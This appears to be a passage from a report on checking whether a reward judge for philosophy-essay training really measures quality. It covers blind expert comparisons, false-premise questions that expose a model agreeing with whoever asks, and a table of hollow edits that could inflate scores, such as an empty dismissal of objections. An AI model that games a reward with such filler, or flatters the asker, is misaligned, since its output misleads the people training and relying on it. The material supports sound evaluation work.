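The most important check is whether philosophers prefer the trained model's essays. They should compare its essays with the untrained model's, without knowing which is which and without seeing the rubric. Their judgments should not be used in training. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for the share of wins is about 10 percentage points. Reading all 200 essays at ten minutes each would take one philosopher around 33 hours, so this check is practical a few times during a project but not after every training step.

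The philosophers should include people who disagree about the questions in the essays. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026), which discusses how to evaluate models' interpretations of literature, recommends keeping each expert's assessment and explanation instead of only the majority view. If half the votes go to the trained model, we need the individual records to tell whether its essays are no better than before or whether one group of philosophers strongly prefers them while another strongly dislikes them.

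Some questions should contain a false or one-sided premise, and others should present the same dispute from each side in turn. A model that agrees with whoever is asking could do well on ordinary essay questions but would fail these.

Before training, the developer can also adapt the edit tests from the medical experiments. Most of the edits below either add a component in name only or damage an important one.

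| Edit | What a good reward should do |
|---|---|
| Add "Some philosophers disagree, but their objections fail" | Stay the same or fall |
| Add "This conclusion follows necessarily" to an invalid argument | Stay the same or fall |
| Mention Kant without using any of his ideas | Stay the same or fall |
| Replace the opponents' view with a weaker one | Fall |
| Remove the premise that the central inference needs | Fall sharply |
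| Reword the essay without changing its meaning | Stay about the same |

The top edit would seriously test the five-criterion reward. If the judge counted that sentence as both naming and answering an objection, essay B would rise from 0.6 to a perfect 1.0. The gate wouldn't prevent this, because B's central inference is valid. It would help to require the essay to state a specific objection and give a reason against it, and to multiply the reply's score by the objection's importance.

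Pairs of real arguments that sound alike can provide a harder test. Cooper and colleagues' dataset contains a critique very similar to the is/ought critique that human raters scored close to 0. Both respond to an argument whose premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and both open with the same sentence. The low-scoring critique faults the premise about what she believes, which only reports a belief. The other faults the premise that all her beliefs are true, which does commit the arguer to a moral claim, and three raters gave it 0.95 to 1. A judge that gives both critiques high scores is rewarding the form of the objection without checking whether it is right.
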